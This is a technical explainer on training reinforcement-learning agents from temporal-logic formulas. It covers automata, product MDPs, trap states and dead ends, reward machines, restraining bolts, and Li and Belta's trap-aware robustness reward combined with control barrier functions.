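# Training reinforcement-learning agents from temporal-logic formulas: product Markov decision processes and trap states

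## Background: rewards, temporal logic and automata

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Choosing these rewards well by hand is hard when a task has several stages and things to avoid on the way. An alternative is to write the task as a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot eventually reaches the dock, and stays off the stairs until then". Software translates the formula into an automaton, a small diagram of states joined by arrows. The automaton runs beside the agent, tracks progress on the task, and determines the reward. Many of these automata contain a trap state, from which nothing the agent does can complete the task.

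Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, proposed temporal logic for proving programs correct, including operating systems, which have no final output to check because they are not supposed to halt. Pnueli reduced correctness to two notions, invariance, which means that a property holds throughout a program's execution, and eventuality, which means that one situation will sooner or later follow another. Vardi and Wolper (1986), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, showed how to build, for any temporal formula, an automaton that accepts exactly the computations satisfying it, and extended the method to programs that behave randomly. This kind of verification, known as model checking, starts from a known model of the system. In the 2010s researchers took up the case where the probabilities are unknown and the agent has to learn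 by acting. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, cite three such papers from 2014. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) both still begin by pairing an automaton with the agent's environment.

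### States, actions and discounted reward

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind depends only on the current state.

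A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to every transition, and the agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of the discounted return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 1 on the first step, about 0.39 on the tenth and about 0.14 on the twentieth. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite. It also means that a small reward soon can beat a larger one later.

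Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one entry $Q(s, a)$ for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

Suppose an agent moves right along a row of three cells and receives a reward of 1 for stepping from the second into the third, where the episode ends. The table starts at zero, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of the goal spreads back one cell per trip, so the first trip changes only the entry for "right from cell 2", to 0.5. The second trip raises "right from cell 1" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 and "right from cell 2" to 0.75. After many trips, the two entries approach 0.9 and 1 respectively.

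If $s'$ ends the episode, there is no future reward to estimate, so the target is $r$ alone. Ending episodes at a state therefore gives that state a value of zero, which is higher than the value of any state followed only by penalties. This will matter when the terminal state is a trap.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that Q-learning finds an optimal policy in the limit if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. To keep visiting them all, the agent commonly takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

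### The key and the door

In one example task, an agent must fetch a key and then open a door. It starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells, with the key in the leftmost cell and the door in the rightmost. The state is only the agent's position. The episode ends when the agent reaches the door, and arriving without the key sets off an alarm and counts as failure.

A reward of 1 for entering the door cell sends the agent straight to the door. If entering the key cell also gives a reward of 1, the agent does better to stay near the key. With $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping off the key cell and back on forever gives a discounted return of about 5.3, counted from the first arrival, while going on to the door gives only about 1.7. Raising the door's reward to 10 removes the incentive to stay, but the agent then skips the key, because the return from the start is 9 for going directly to the door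 and about 6.8 for going by way of the key.

Changing the reward values does not help. For any reward that depends only on positions and moves, some optimal policy always takes the same action in a given position. Every such policy fails the task, because in the middle cell the agent has to go left before it has the key and right afterwards. A failing policy therefore gets at least as much reward as the correct behaviour.

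Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove something more general. They consider three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each they find cases that no reward on the current state, action and next state can capture. In one small example there are two states with two actions each, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal makes the forbidden one optimal too. (If the three may differ in value, a suitable reward does exist.)

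These results assume a fixed set of states, and the corridor problem can be solved by enlarging that set. One extra bit, "has the key", is enough. A reward of 1 for entering the door cell with the bit set expresses the task, and ordinary Q-learning works on the enlarged states. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a task with the same structure, in which an agent fetches coffee and takes it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward depends on history if the state is only the agent's location, but it is Markovian if the state also includes the state of a small machine that records whether the agent has the coffee. Temporal logic lets us derive such a machine from a description of the task instead of designing it by hand.

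### Formulas about sequences of labels

The description starts from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. The corridor example uses two, *key* and *door*. A state's label is the set of propositions true in it, so the key cell has the label {key} and the middle cell has the empty label ∅. A run of the agent produces a sequence of labels. Fetching the key and then going to the door gives ∅, ∅, {key}, ∅, ∅, ∅, {door}.

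Linear temporal logic (LTL) makes statements about infinite sequences of this kind. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) it has four main operators:

- Next, X φ: φ holds one step from now. *X key* means that the agent will be at the key after one step.
- Eventually, F φ: φ holds now or at some later step. *F door* means that the agent gets to the door sooner or later.
- Always, G φ: φ holds now and at every later step. *G ¬door* means that the agent never goes to the door.
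- Until, φ U ψ: ψ holds at some step, and φ at every step before it. *¬door U key* means that the agent reaches the key and keeps away from the door until it does.

Some authors write ○, ◇ and □ for the first three. Operators combine: Yang and colleagues express the classic exercise of swinging up a pendulum and balancing it as F G *up*, "eventually the pendulum is up for good". The corridor task becomes

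(¬door U key) ∧ F door.

The looser formula F (key ∧ F door) also requires the agent to get the key and then reach the door, but it allows the agent to visit the door before it has the key.

A formula is either true or false of a complete run. Since the world is random, a policy satisfies the formula with some probability, called the satisfaction probability, which the agent should maximize. Reaching the door on step seven counts as much towards this objective as reaching it on step seven million, but the discounted return of the second run is practically zero. Much of the difficulty in turning formulas into rewards comes from this mismatch.

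### When a run settles the matter

A formula is co-safe if every run that satisfies it has a finite prefix that guarantees satisfaction, whatever happens afterwards. Such a prefix is called a good prefix. The corridor task is co-safe because its formula is satisfied once the agent has reached the key and then the door. In *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024) guarantee co-safety with a simple grammar that allows "not" only directly before an atomic proposition and excludes "always".

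The negation of a safety formula is co-safe. Every run that violates a safety formula therefore has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. For example, G ¬fire, "never touch the fire", is a safety formula, and its negation, F fire, is co-safe. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) uses this relation to build an automaton from the negated formula that recognises the bad prefixes of the original.

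A few formulas belong to both classes. For example, the first two labels determine whether a ∧ X a ("*a* holds now and at the next step") is true.

Recurrence formulas require something to happen infinitely often. For example, G F dock means "keep returning to the dock forever", which suits a robot that must keep recharging. No finite stretch of behaviour can show whether the formula holds, because the robot may stop returning after any number of visits, or resume its visits after any absence and continue them forever.

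A run that satisfies a co-safe formula does so within finitely many steps, but a run can violate the formula without ever reaching a step at which success becomes impossible. In the corridor, an agent that goes to the door first has failed as soon as it gets there. An agent that paces up and down forever also fails, even though it could still succeed at any point along the way. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) therefore distinguishes an agent that has not satisfied a formula from one that has violated it by entering a state from which success is impossible.

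### Finite and Büchi automata

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, one of them initial and some of them accepting, and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and label. The condition on labels under which it moves from one state to another is called a guard. The automaton accepts a finite sequence if it is in an accepting state at the end. For every co-safe formula there is an automaton of this kind that accepts exactly the good prefixes. The one for the corridor task has four states:

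| Current state | Next state on ∅ | Next state on {key} | Next state on {door} |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0: no key yet (initial) | q0 | q1 | q3 |
| q1: key fetched | q1 | q1 | q2 |
| q2: task complete (accepting) | q2 | q2 | q2 |
| q3: door before key | q3 | q3 | q3 |

The table omits the label {key, door} because it never occurs in the corridor. The difference between q0 and q1 is the bit of memory that the reward was missing.

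An automaton's accepting states can mark failure. *RECREG* (2026), a method for keeping an agent safe while it learns, uses a finite automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of a safety property, so the agent aims to avoid the accepting states.

For endless tasks the sequence has no last label, so acceptance needs another definition. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts one if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Two states are enough for G F *dock*. The automaton is in the accepting state after each label that contains *dock* and in the other state otherwise.

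Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula. One exception is F G *a*, which means "eventually *a* holds forever". Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the sequences that satisfy this formula. While it reads labels with *a*, it must eventually visit an accepting state, because *a* might hold forever from then on. If it then reads one label without *a*, followed by more labels with *a*, it must visit an accepting state again for the same reason. Repeating this forever produces a sequence that the automaton accepts even though *a* keeps failing, which contradicts the assumption. Formulas like this one need a nondeterministic automaton, such as a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, or a different acceptance condition, such as that of a Rabin automaton.

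### Trap states and dead ends

In the corridor automaton, q3 has no arrow to any other state. It is a trap state, an automaton state from which acceptance is impossible whatever labels follow. This means that no path leads from it to an accepting state in a finite automaton, or to a cycle containing an accepting state in a Büchi automaton. Several states that lead only to one another can also form a trap. An ordinary search of the automaton's graph finds all the traps before the agent takes a step, and it requires no knowledge of the agent's environment.

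A dead end, unlike a trap state, is a state of the product MDP, whose states each pair a world state with an automaton state. From a dead end, no policy has any chance of satisfying the formula. Every pair containing a trap state is a dead end, but there can be others. For example, an agent might fall into a pit in the corridor between the start and the key and be unable to climb out. The agent has broken no rule, and the automaton is still in q0. The automaton's graph still has a path through q1 to q2, but the agent will never produce the labels needed to follow it.

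Finding dead ends of this second sort requires knowledge of the world. When the sets of states and actions are finite, it is enough to know which transitions have a probability above zero, but a learning agent starts without even that. Yang and colleagues give a minimal example with three world states, *g*, *h* and *q*, and the formula F *h*. From *g*, one action leads to *h* with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the agent in *g*; the other action does the same with *q* in place of *h*. The automaton for F *h* has two states, "not yet" and "done", and neither is a trap, but *q* is a dead end because the agent cannot reach *h* from it. The agent does not know in advance which action leads to *q*, and it cannot tell the two actions apart until one of them moves it out of *g*.

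## From a formula to a product: a robot that collects flags

Kwon and colleagues illustrate the construction with a robot on a grid. The robot has to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, and must not touch a yellow flag before it has both. It collects a flag by entering the flag's cell. With the propositions *o*, *b* and *y* for being at an orange, blue or yellow flag, the formula is

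(¬y) U ((o ∧ ((¬y) U b)) ∨ (b ∧ ((¬y) U o))).

The formula requires the robot to avoid yellow until it reaches the orange flag and then to keep avoiding yellow until it reaches the blue flag, or to do the same with the flags in the opposite order. Once the robot has collected both flags this way, the formula stays satisfied even if the robot later touches yellow, so the formula is co-safe. A shorter formula, ((¬y) U o) ∧ ((¬y) U b), is true of exactly the same runs.

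### Five answers to "what remains to be done?"

To build the automaton, we work out what the robot still has to do after each label. This remaining task is itself a formula, and each different formula becomes a state. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) builds automata this way, with one rewriting rule per operator. The rule for "until" is that a run satisfies α U β if it satisfies β now, or if it satisfies α now and α U β from the next step.

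At the start, the whole formula, call it φ, remains. The empty label leaves φ unchanged, because the robot has neither collected anything nor touched yellow. After {o}, (¬y) U b remains. (Strictly, the rule gives "(¬y) U b, or φ again", but every run that satisfies φ also satisfies (¬y) U b, so the second option adds nothing.) After {b}, (¬y) U o remains. After {y}, the robot has reached neither flag it needs and has broken the condition ¬y, so both ways of satisfying the "until" fail and the remaining formula is "false".

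Continuing from the new formulas produces only one more, "true", when the robot reaches the second flag. That makes five states:

| State | Still to do | On ∅ | On {o} | On {b} | On {y} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | both flags | q0 | q_b | q_o | q3 |
| q_b | blue flag | q_b | q_b | q4 | q3 |
| q_o | orange flag | q_o | q4 | q_o | q3 |
| q3 (trap) | impossible | q3 | q3 | q3 | q3 |
| q4 (accepting) | nothing | q4 | q4 | q4 | q4 |

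The subscripts in q_b and q_o stand for the missing flag; Kwon and colleagues number these two states q1 and q2. No label can turn "false" into anything else, so the automaton can never leave q3. If the robot collects orange, touches yellow and then collects blue, it ends up with both flags, but the automaton goes from q0 to q_b to q3 and stays there.

A trap state can have a formula other than "false". For example, F (o ∧ ¬o) cannot be satisfied, but the rewriting rule for "eventually" leaves it unchanged after every label. A search of the automaton's graph finds such a state, and minimisation merges it with "false" because the two accept the same continuations.

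Three propositions allow eight labels, but the table shows only the four that occur when each cell holds at most one flag. A translation tool doesn't take the grid as input, so its guards cover all eight. The guard from q_b to q4 is *b*, and the guard from q_b to q3 is *y ∧ ¬b*. A cell with both a blue and a yellow flag would therefore complete the task from q_b, because "until" forbids yellow only at the steps before blue.

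### The product MDP

Let the world be an MDP with states $S$, initial state $s_0$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ and a labelling function $L$, which gives the label of each state. Let the automaton have states $Q$, initial state $q_0$ and transition function $\delta$, so that $\delta(q, \ell)$ is the next state after label $\ell$. The product MDP has

- states: all pairs $\langle s, q \rangle$ with $s$ in $S$ and $q$ in $Q$;
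- initial state: $\langle s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)) \rangle$;
- actions: the same set $A$;
- transition probabilities:

$$P^{\otimes}(\langle s', q' \rangle \mid \langle s, q \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The robot moves first, and the automaton then reads the label of the cell where the robot ends up. Suppose the robot is in a cell *c* next to the orange flag, and that moving right takes it to the flag with probability 0.8, takes it into a yellow cell with probability 0.1, and leaves it in place with probability 0.1. From ⟨c, q0⟩, moving right then leads to ⟨orange, q_b⟩, ⟨yellow, q3⟩ and ⟨c, q0⟩ with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. From ⟨c, q_o⟩, it leads with probability 0.8 to ⟨orange, q4⟩, which completes the task.

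The probabilities still add up to 1 because a deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each label. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton may also jump to another state without reading a label. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn each of these jumps into an extra action, which changes the automaton state with probability 1 and leaves the robot where it is. Their algorithm also starts from ⟨s0, q0⟩ without reading the first label, a difference that matters only if the starting cell's label would change the automaton state.

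### Running the automaton during learning

One of the policies that Kwon and colleagues consider takes the robot to the orange flag in 16 steps and to a blue flag in 4 more:

| Step | Label | Automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | ∅ | q0 |
| 16 | {o} | q_b |
| 17–19 | ∅ | q_b |
| 20 | {b} | q4 |

The last move goes from the pair (row 6, column 4; q_b) to the pair (row 6, column 5; q4). Under another policy, the robot walks straight to the yellow flag and enters q3 at step 5, which ends the episode. Under a third, it reaches a blue flag after 10 steps but not the orange one before the episode ends at step 25. That run stops in q_o, with the task neither completed nor made impossible.

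The program can produce these sequences by storing only the current automaton state *q*, without listing all the product states. After each action, the environment returns the new cell *s'*, and the program finds the cell's label and uses it to look up *q'* in the automaton's table. It then computes the reward and updates the entry for the pair ⟨s, q⟩ and the chosen action, as in ordinary Q-learning. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this running the product "on the fly". The program needs the labels of the cells the robot visits but not the transition probabilities, because the environment supplies the random outcomes.

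### Memory in the world

A policy on the product can be memoryless, choosing an action $\pi(s, q)$ from the current pair alone. In the world, the same policy has memory, because at time $t$ it chooses $\pi(s_t, q_t)$, where $q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, L(s_t))$, so the action depends on earlier cells through $q_t$. For the flag task, $q_t$ has five possible values, so the memory fits in three bits.

Remembering *q* is enough to do as well as any policy that uses the entire history. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) uses a result by Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi that every policy on the product has an equivalent policy in the world with the same rewards, and vice versa, even if the policy in the world depends on the entire history. At least one optimal policy on the product depends only on the current pair, so its equivalent in the world needs to remember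 only *q*.

The automaton state does the work that the "has the key" bit did in the corridor. Halfway between the two flags, the robot should go towards blue in q_b and towards orange in q_o, and a reward for reaching blue after orange, without touching yellow, becomes "pay 1 for moving from q_b to q4". (Rewards for partial progress are harder to choose, as Kwon and colleagues found with the same task.)

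For the satisfaction probability, what counts is whether the automaton gets to q4. Let $V(s, q)$ be the highest probability of completing the task from a pair. Then $V(s, q_4) = 1$ and $V(s, q_3) = 0$ for every cell, and for the other automaton states

$$V(s, q) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s', \delta(q, L(s'))).$$

A run that enters q3 contributes nothing to this probability, no matter which flags the robot collects later, so a program can end the episode there.

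### A one-way door

A one-way door, like the pit in the corridor, can create a dead end whose automaton state is not a trap state. Suppose a wall divides the grid into two rooms, with the only orange flag in the first and the only blue flag in the second. The robot starts in the first room and can go through a door to the second, but it can't come back. If it goes through without the orange flag and collects the blue one, the automaton moves to q_o. The table still has an arrow from q_o to q4 on {o}, but the robot can no longer reach a cell with that label.

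A cell behind the door is a dead end in automaton states q0 and q_o, but not in q_b, because a robot that collected the orange flag before going through the door can still finish. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a 3 × 3 test grid with a similar hazard, where a robot that enters the top row gets trapped.

Such dead ends also complicate the calculation of $V$. Suppose the robot can wander in the second room forever without touching yellow. The correct value for the pairs there with q0 or q_o is 0, but the equation above also holds if they all have the value 1, because each value is then an average of 1s. Iteration finds the correct values if it starts from 0 everywhere except in q4, but if it starts from 1 everywhere except in q3, the values of these pairs stay at 1.

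A rule that ends episodes in trap states will not stop a run behind the door either. De Giacomo and colleagues end an episode when the automaton accepts, when it reaches a state from which success is impossible, or when the agent has taken a maximum number of actions. Only the action limit applies here, and it cuts off slow robots as well as those that cannot finish.

### The cost of compilation

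This automaton has only five states, but compilation can produce enormous ones. Each state is a Boolean combination of temporal subformulas of the original formula. Duret-Lutz and colleagues keep the number of states finite by treating each temporal subformula as an independent true-or-false variable and merging combinations that are then equivalent. With *n* variables there are $2^n$ truth assignments, and so $2^{2^n}$ different combinations. The flag formula has three "until" subformulas, so there can be at most 256 states, of which five occur.

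The double exponential is unavoidable in general. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* proves a lower bound of $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$ states for a formula of size *n*, which matches the upper bound of $2^{2^{O(n)}}$. One exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other from making that automaton deterministic. The blow-up also occurs for co-safe formulas. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that an earlier proof of a doubly exponential lower bound used a language that is both safe and co-safe.

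Papers give different figures partly because they count different things. De Giacomo and colleagues write in one sentence that the agent may need exponentially many additional features and that the automaton is doubly exponential. Both figures are right, since $2^n$ bits can number $2^{2^n}$ states. The type of automaton matters too. Hasanbeig and colleagues prefer limit-deterministic automata, which are only exponentially large for one fragment of LTL, but *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (2017) gives the optimal size for full LTL as $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ again. Papers also define *n* differently. Lidell and Piterman (2026), in *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*, count distinct subformulas that are atomic or temporal. By that measure the flag formula has size 6, although it contains 16 symbols, not counting brackets.

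For the tasks people give to robots, whether the goals have a fixed order often matters more than these bounds. Collecting ten flags in a fixed order while avoiding yellow takes 12 automaton states, one for each number of flags collected, from zero to ten, and one trap. Collecting them in any order takes 1,025, one for each of the $2^{10}$ possible sets of collected flags and one trap. On a grid of 100 cells, the product has 1,200 states with a fixed order and 102,500 without one.

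Spot, a free library described in *Teaching LTL and ω-automata with Spot* (2026), translates LTL formulas into many kinds of automata. MONA can be used for formulas about finite sequences, but *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017) explains that the formula must first be rewritten in first-order logic. In *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026), Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues reinterpret co-safe formulas as conditions on finite prefixes, so the tools for finite sequences work for them too, and finite automata are easy to minimise. Version 2.15 of Spot builds minimal automata for a class of formulas that includes the syntactically co-safe ones, and minimisation added almost nothing to the running time in tests by Duret-Lutz and colleagues.

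The worst case is uncommon in benchmarks. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) used Spot on 1,145 formulas from a controller-synthesis competition, and automaton construction exceeded the 300-second limit for only 30 of them. Software can also create automaton states only when it needs them, as in Lidell and Piterman's construction. Some learning methods give the agent the remaining formula instead of compiling an automaton.

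### Reward machines

An automaton for a co-safe formula either accepts a run or does not. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced, is a finite-state machine that also assigns a reward to each transition. We can turn the flag automaton into a reward machine by giving a reward of 1 to transitions that enter q4 from another state and 0 to all others. The formula does not determine the reward for entering q3, so the designer has to choose one, such as 0 or a penalty. A designer can also write a reward machine by hand, without a formula.

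Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a black box. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the learning algorithm access to the machine, so it can learn more from each step. If the robot steps onto the orange flag while the machine is in q0, the algorithm can also look up what that step would have done in every other state. In q_o it would have completed the task, and in q_b it would have changed nothing. One move on the grid thus provides an update for each machine state. This works with algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about behaviour other than the agent's own.

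### Restraining bolts

In the flag task, the labels depend on the robot's cell, which the robot observes. De Giacomo and colleagues instead use an automaton with its own sensors, which reads propositions that the agent does not perceive. They call it a "restraining bolt", after a device in *Star Wars* that restricts what a droid can do. The automaton passes only its current state and some additional rewards to the agent.

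One of their examples is a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot perceives its own position and the locations of items and people. The bolt also tracks each person's identity, age and what they have received. Its formula requires the robot to serve everyone exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. Serving anyone a second drink violates the formula irreversibly. In another example, the video game Breakout, the agent perceives the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracks the bricks and rewards the agent for clearing the columns from left to right.

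De Giacomo and colleagues argue that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own observations and the automaton state, without the hidden propositions. Their proof uses the fact that the next automaton state depends only on the current one and the next label. It also requires the probabilities of the next label to depend only on the agent's observation, the automaton state and the action, which is not always true. Suppose the bolt's sensors detect the colour of a traffic light, the agent's do not, and the formula forbids crossing on red. While the agent waits, the automaton is in the same state whether the light is red or green, but crossing is more likely to violate the formula when the light is red. The product of observations and automaton states is then not an MDP, so the proof fails.

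The agents learned to comply in the experiments. With two guests and four deliveries, the party robot found a satisfying policy after about one minute of simulation, and the Breakout agent that could only move its paddle trained for an hour on a 4 × 5 wall of bricks. These times are weak evidence of reliability, because De Giacomo and colleagues set a separate time limit for each problem, long enough for the agent always to find a compliant policy. They also used extra rewards, which the paper does not describe, for progress through the automaton. They do not guarantee that the agent obeys the formula during or after training, and the bolt does not block any action. Verifying a trained policy would first require a model of how the agent's actions affect the propositions that only the bolt can detect.

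## A mobile robot with a trap state in its reward and its controller

The flag robot moves from cell to cell, and at each step it either touches a flag or does not. A wheeled robot moves through continuous space, and it learns little at first from a reward for completing the whole task, because random driving hardly ever completes it. Li and Belta therefore reward their robot at every step for how close it is to the next stage of the task. Earlier versions of this reward did not account for trap states. Li and Belta include trap states in the reward and also use them to correct the robot's actions before it carries them out.

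### Robustness

The measure of closeness comes from Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, who proposed a language called truncated linear temporal logic. Its formulas describe finite trajectories, such as one training episode, and its basic statements are inequalities about the state, such as "the distance to the dock is less than 0.5". Every formula has a robustness, written ρ, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. The rules for calculating it are short:

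- The robustness of $f(s) < c$ is $c - f(s)$.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, and "always" takes the smallest.

For example, take the formula F (s < 10) and a trajectory with the two states 11 and 5. The inequality has robustness −1 in the first state and 5 in the second, so the formula has robustness 5.

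Li, Vasile and Belta used the robustness of the entire formula as the reward. In one simulated task, a three-joint arm had to reach a goal, stay within 0.2 of it and avoid two obstacles. If the arm settles 0.05 from the goal but cuts 0.3 deep into an obstacle on the way, the goal condition has robustness 0.15 and the obstacle condition has −0.3. The reward is the lower of the two, −0.3, so settling closer to the goal would not raise it. The arm learned faster with this reward than with hand-written ones, and its final policies had higher robustness. However, comparing final policies by robustness favours the new method, because robustness is what it maximises.

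A reward of this kind comes only at the end of an episode, so the agent gets a single number for several hundred actions. An automaton makes it possible to reward each step. Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent satisfied a guard leading out of the current automaton state, and 0 otherwise, so the agent still got no feedback on its progress until it satisfied one of these guards.

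### A reward for approaching the nearest exit

A year later the same researchers replaced the 0 or 1 with robustness. Li, Ma and Belta (2018), in *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations*, call their construction an FSA-augmented MDP, where FSA stands for finite-state automaton. It is a product MDP with the reward

$$\tilde r = \rho(s', D_q), \qquad D_q = \bigvee_{q' \neq q} \psi_{q,q'}$$

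Here $s'$ is the robot's new state, $q$ is the automaton state before the move, and $\psi_{q,q'}$ is the guard on the edge from $q$ to $q'$. The formula $D_q$ joins all the guards leading out of $q$ with "or". It has to leave out the edge from $q$ back to itself, because otherwise some guard would always hold. Since "or" takes the largest value, the reward depends only on the guard that is closest to holding.

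The example is a robot on a line that has to visit two regions in either order, one between 3 and 5 and the other between 8 and 10. At position 6, the robustness of "in the first region" is −1 and that of "in the second region" is −2, so the reward is the larger of the two, −1. It rises to −0.5 at position 5.5 and to 1 at position 4, the middle of the first region. After the robot visits the first region, the automaton changes state and only the second region counts. In the experiments, a robot arm learned to move its gripper to within 5 cm of three coloured discs, in a fixed order in one task and in any order in the other, with the help of 50 human demonstrations for each task. Neither task had a trap state, so every transition out of an automaton state was progress towards completing the task.

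The situation changes when a formula can be violated for good. In an example that Li and Belta use, there are three circular regions A, B and C, and the robot has to visit C first and then A or B:

(F A ∨ F B) ∧ F C ∧ ((¬A ∧ ¬B) U C).

If the regions do not overlap, the automaton works as follows:

| State | Still to do | On entering C | On entering A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (initial) | C, then A or B | q1 | trap |
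| q1 | A or B | q1 | accepting |
| accepting | nothing | accepting | accepting |
| trap | impossible | trap | trap |

The guard "in A or in B" leads to the trap from q0 and to success from q1. Suppose each region has radius 1, and the robot starts in q0, 1 from the edge of A and 4.2 from the edge of C, with B far away. If the trap edge is among the exits, $D_{q_0}$ is "in C, or in A, or in B", and the reward at the start is the larger of −4.2 and −1, which is −1. It rises to 0 at the edge of A and to 1 at A's centre. The robot could get the same reward at the centre of C, but A is closer, so the agent receives its best immediate rewards for violating the task.

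### The corrected reward

Li and Belta remove the trap edge from $D_q$ and add a second term that penalises entering the trap:

$$\tilde r = \min\bigl(\rho(s', D_q),\; c_r\,\rho(s', \neg\psi_{q,\mathrm{trap}})\bigr)$$

The designer chooses the positive weight $c_r$. In q0, $D_q$ is now "in C", and $\neg\psi_{q,\mathrm{trap}}$ is "outside A and outside B". At the starting point the first term is −4.2 and the second is positive, so the reward is −4.2. The robot no longer gains reward by approaching A unless this also brings it closer to C.

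Whether the penalty has any effect depends on $c_r$. Suppose a move takes the robot to a point 0.8 inside the edge of A and 2 outside the edge of C. The first term is −2 and the second is $-0.8\,c_r$. With $c_r = 1$, the minimum is −2, the same reward the robot would receive without A. With $c_r = 5$, the second term is −4, which becomes the minimum, so the violation lowers the reward.

The weight of 5 does not solve the problem everywhere. At a distance of 2 from C, the robot has to be more than 0.4 inside A before the penalty exceeds the distance. If it only clips the edge of A, its reward for that move is unchanged, even though the task has failed. The penalty also has no effect before the robot enters a forbidden region, however close it gets. Outside A and B the second term is positive, and the first is negative until the robot reaches C, so the minimum is the first term.

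The formula gives no value for the rewards that follow a violation. The only edge out of the trap state leads back to it, so $D_q$ has no guards. One could treat an empty "or" as false and give it the lowest possible robustness, but Li and Belta do not specify a value. The choice matters because most rewards outside the trap are negative. If the program assigned 0 in the trap state, a robot 2 away from C could raise its reward from −2 to 0 per step by driving into A.

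### A constraint on every action

With this reward, the agent can learn to avoid the trap state only by entering it. Li and Belta allow this during learning and continue the episode after a violation. When testing a trained policy, the user can choose to end the run as soon as the automaton enters the trap. Learning from violations is acceptable in simulation, but a physical robot may damage itself or hurt someone during a violation. Li and Belta therefore add a control barrier function, which keeps the robot out of the trap state without relying on what the agent has learned.

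A barrier function $h(s)$ is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe area. For region A, it can be the distance from the robot to the region's edge. The controller allows only actions that satisfy

$$\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a robot 2 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. The permitted speed falls to zero at the edge, so a robot that starts in the safe area never leaves it.

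To enforce this condition, the controller has to predict how an action will change $h$. Li and Belta assume that the robot moves according to $\dot s = f(s) + g(s)\,a$, where $f$ describes its motion when it takes no action and $g$ describes the effect of the action $a$. The condition then becomes

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}\bigl(f(s) + g(s)\,a\bigr) + \alpha h(s) \ge 0$$

which is a linear inequality in $a$. A standard optimisation routine, a quadratic program, finds the smallest correction to the agent's action that satisfies it. If the agent wants to drive towards A at 1 metre per second from 40 centimetres away, the controller subtracts 0.6 and the robot approaches at 0.4. If the agent wants to drive away, the correction is zero.

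The automaton determines which constraints apply. At each step, if the current automaton state has an edge to a trap state, the program negates the guard on that edge and turns the result into conditions that must all hold. In q0, the two constraints are "outside A" and "outside B". Once the robot has visited C, the automaton is in q1, which has no edge to the trap, so the robot may enter A. A negated guard can contain alternatives, such as "in B or outside C". Li and Belta's formula then enforces the alternative with the lowest robustness, which is stricter than necessary because keeping any one of them true would be enough.

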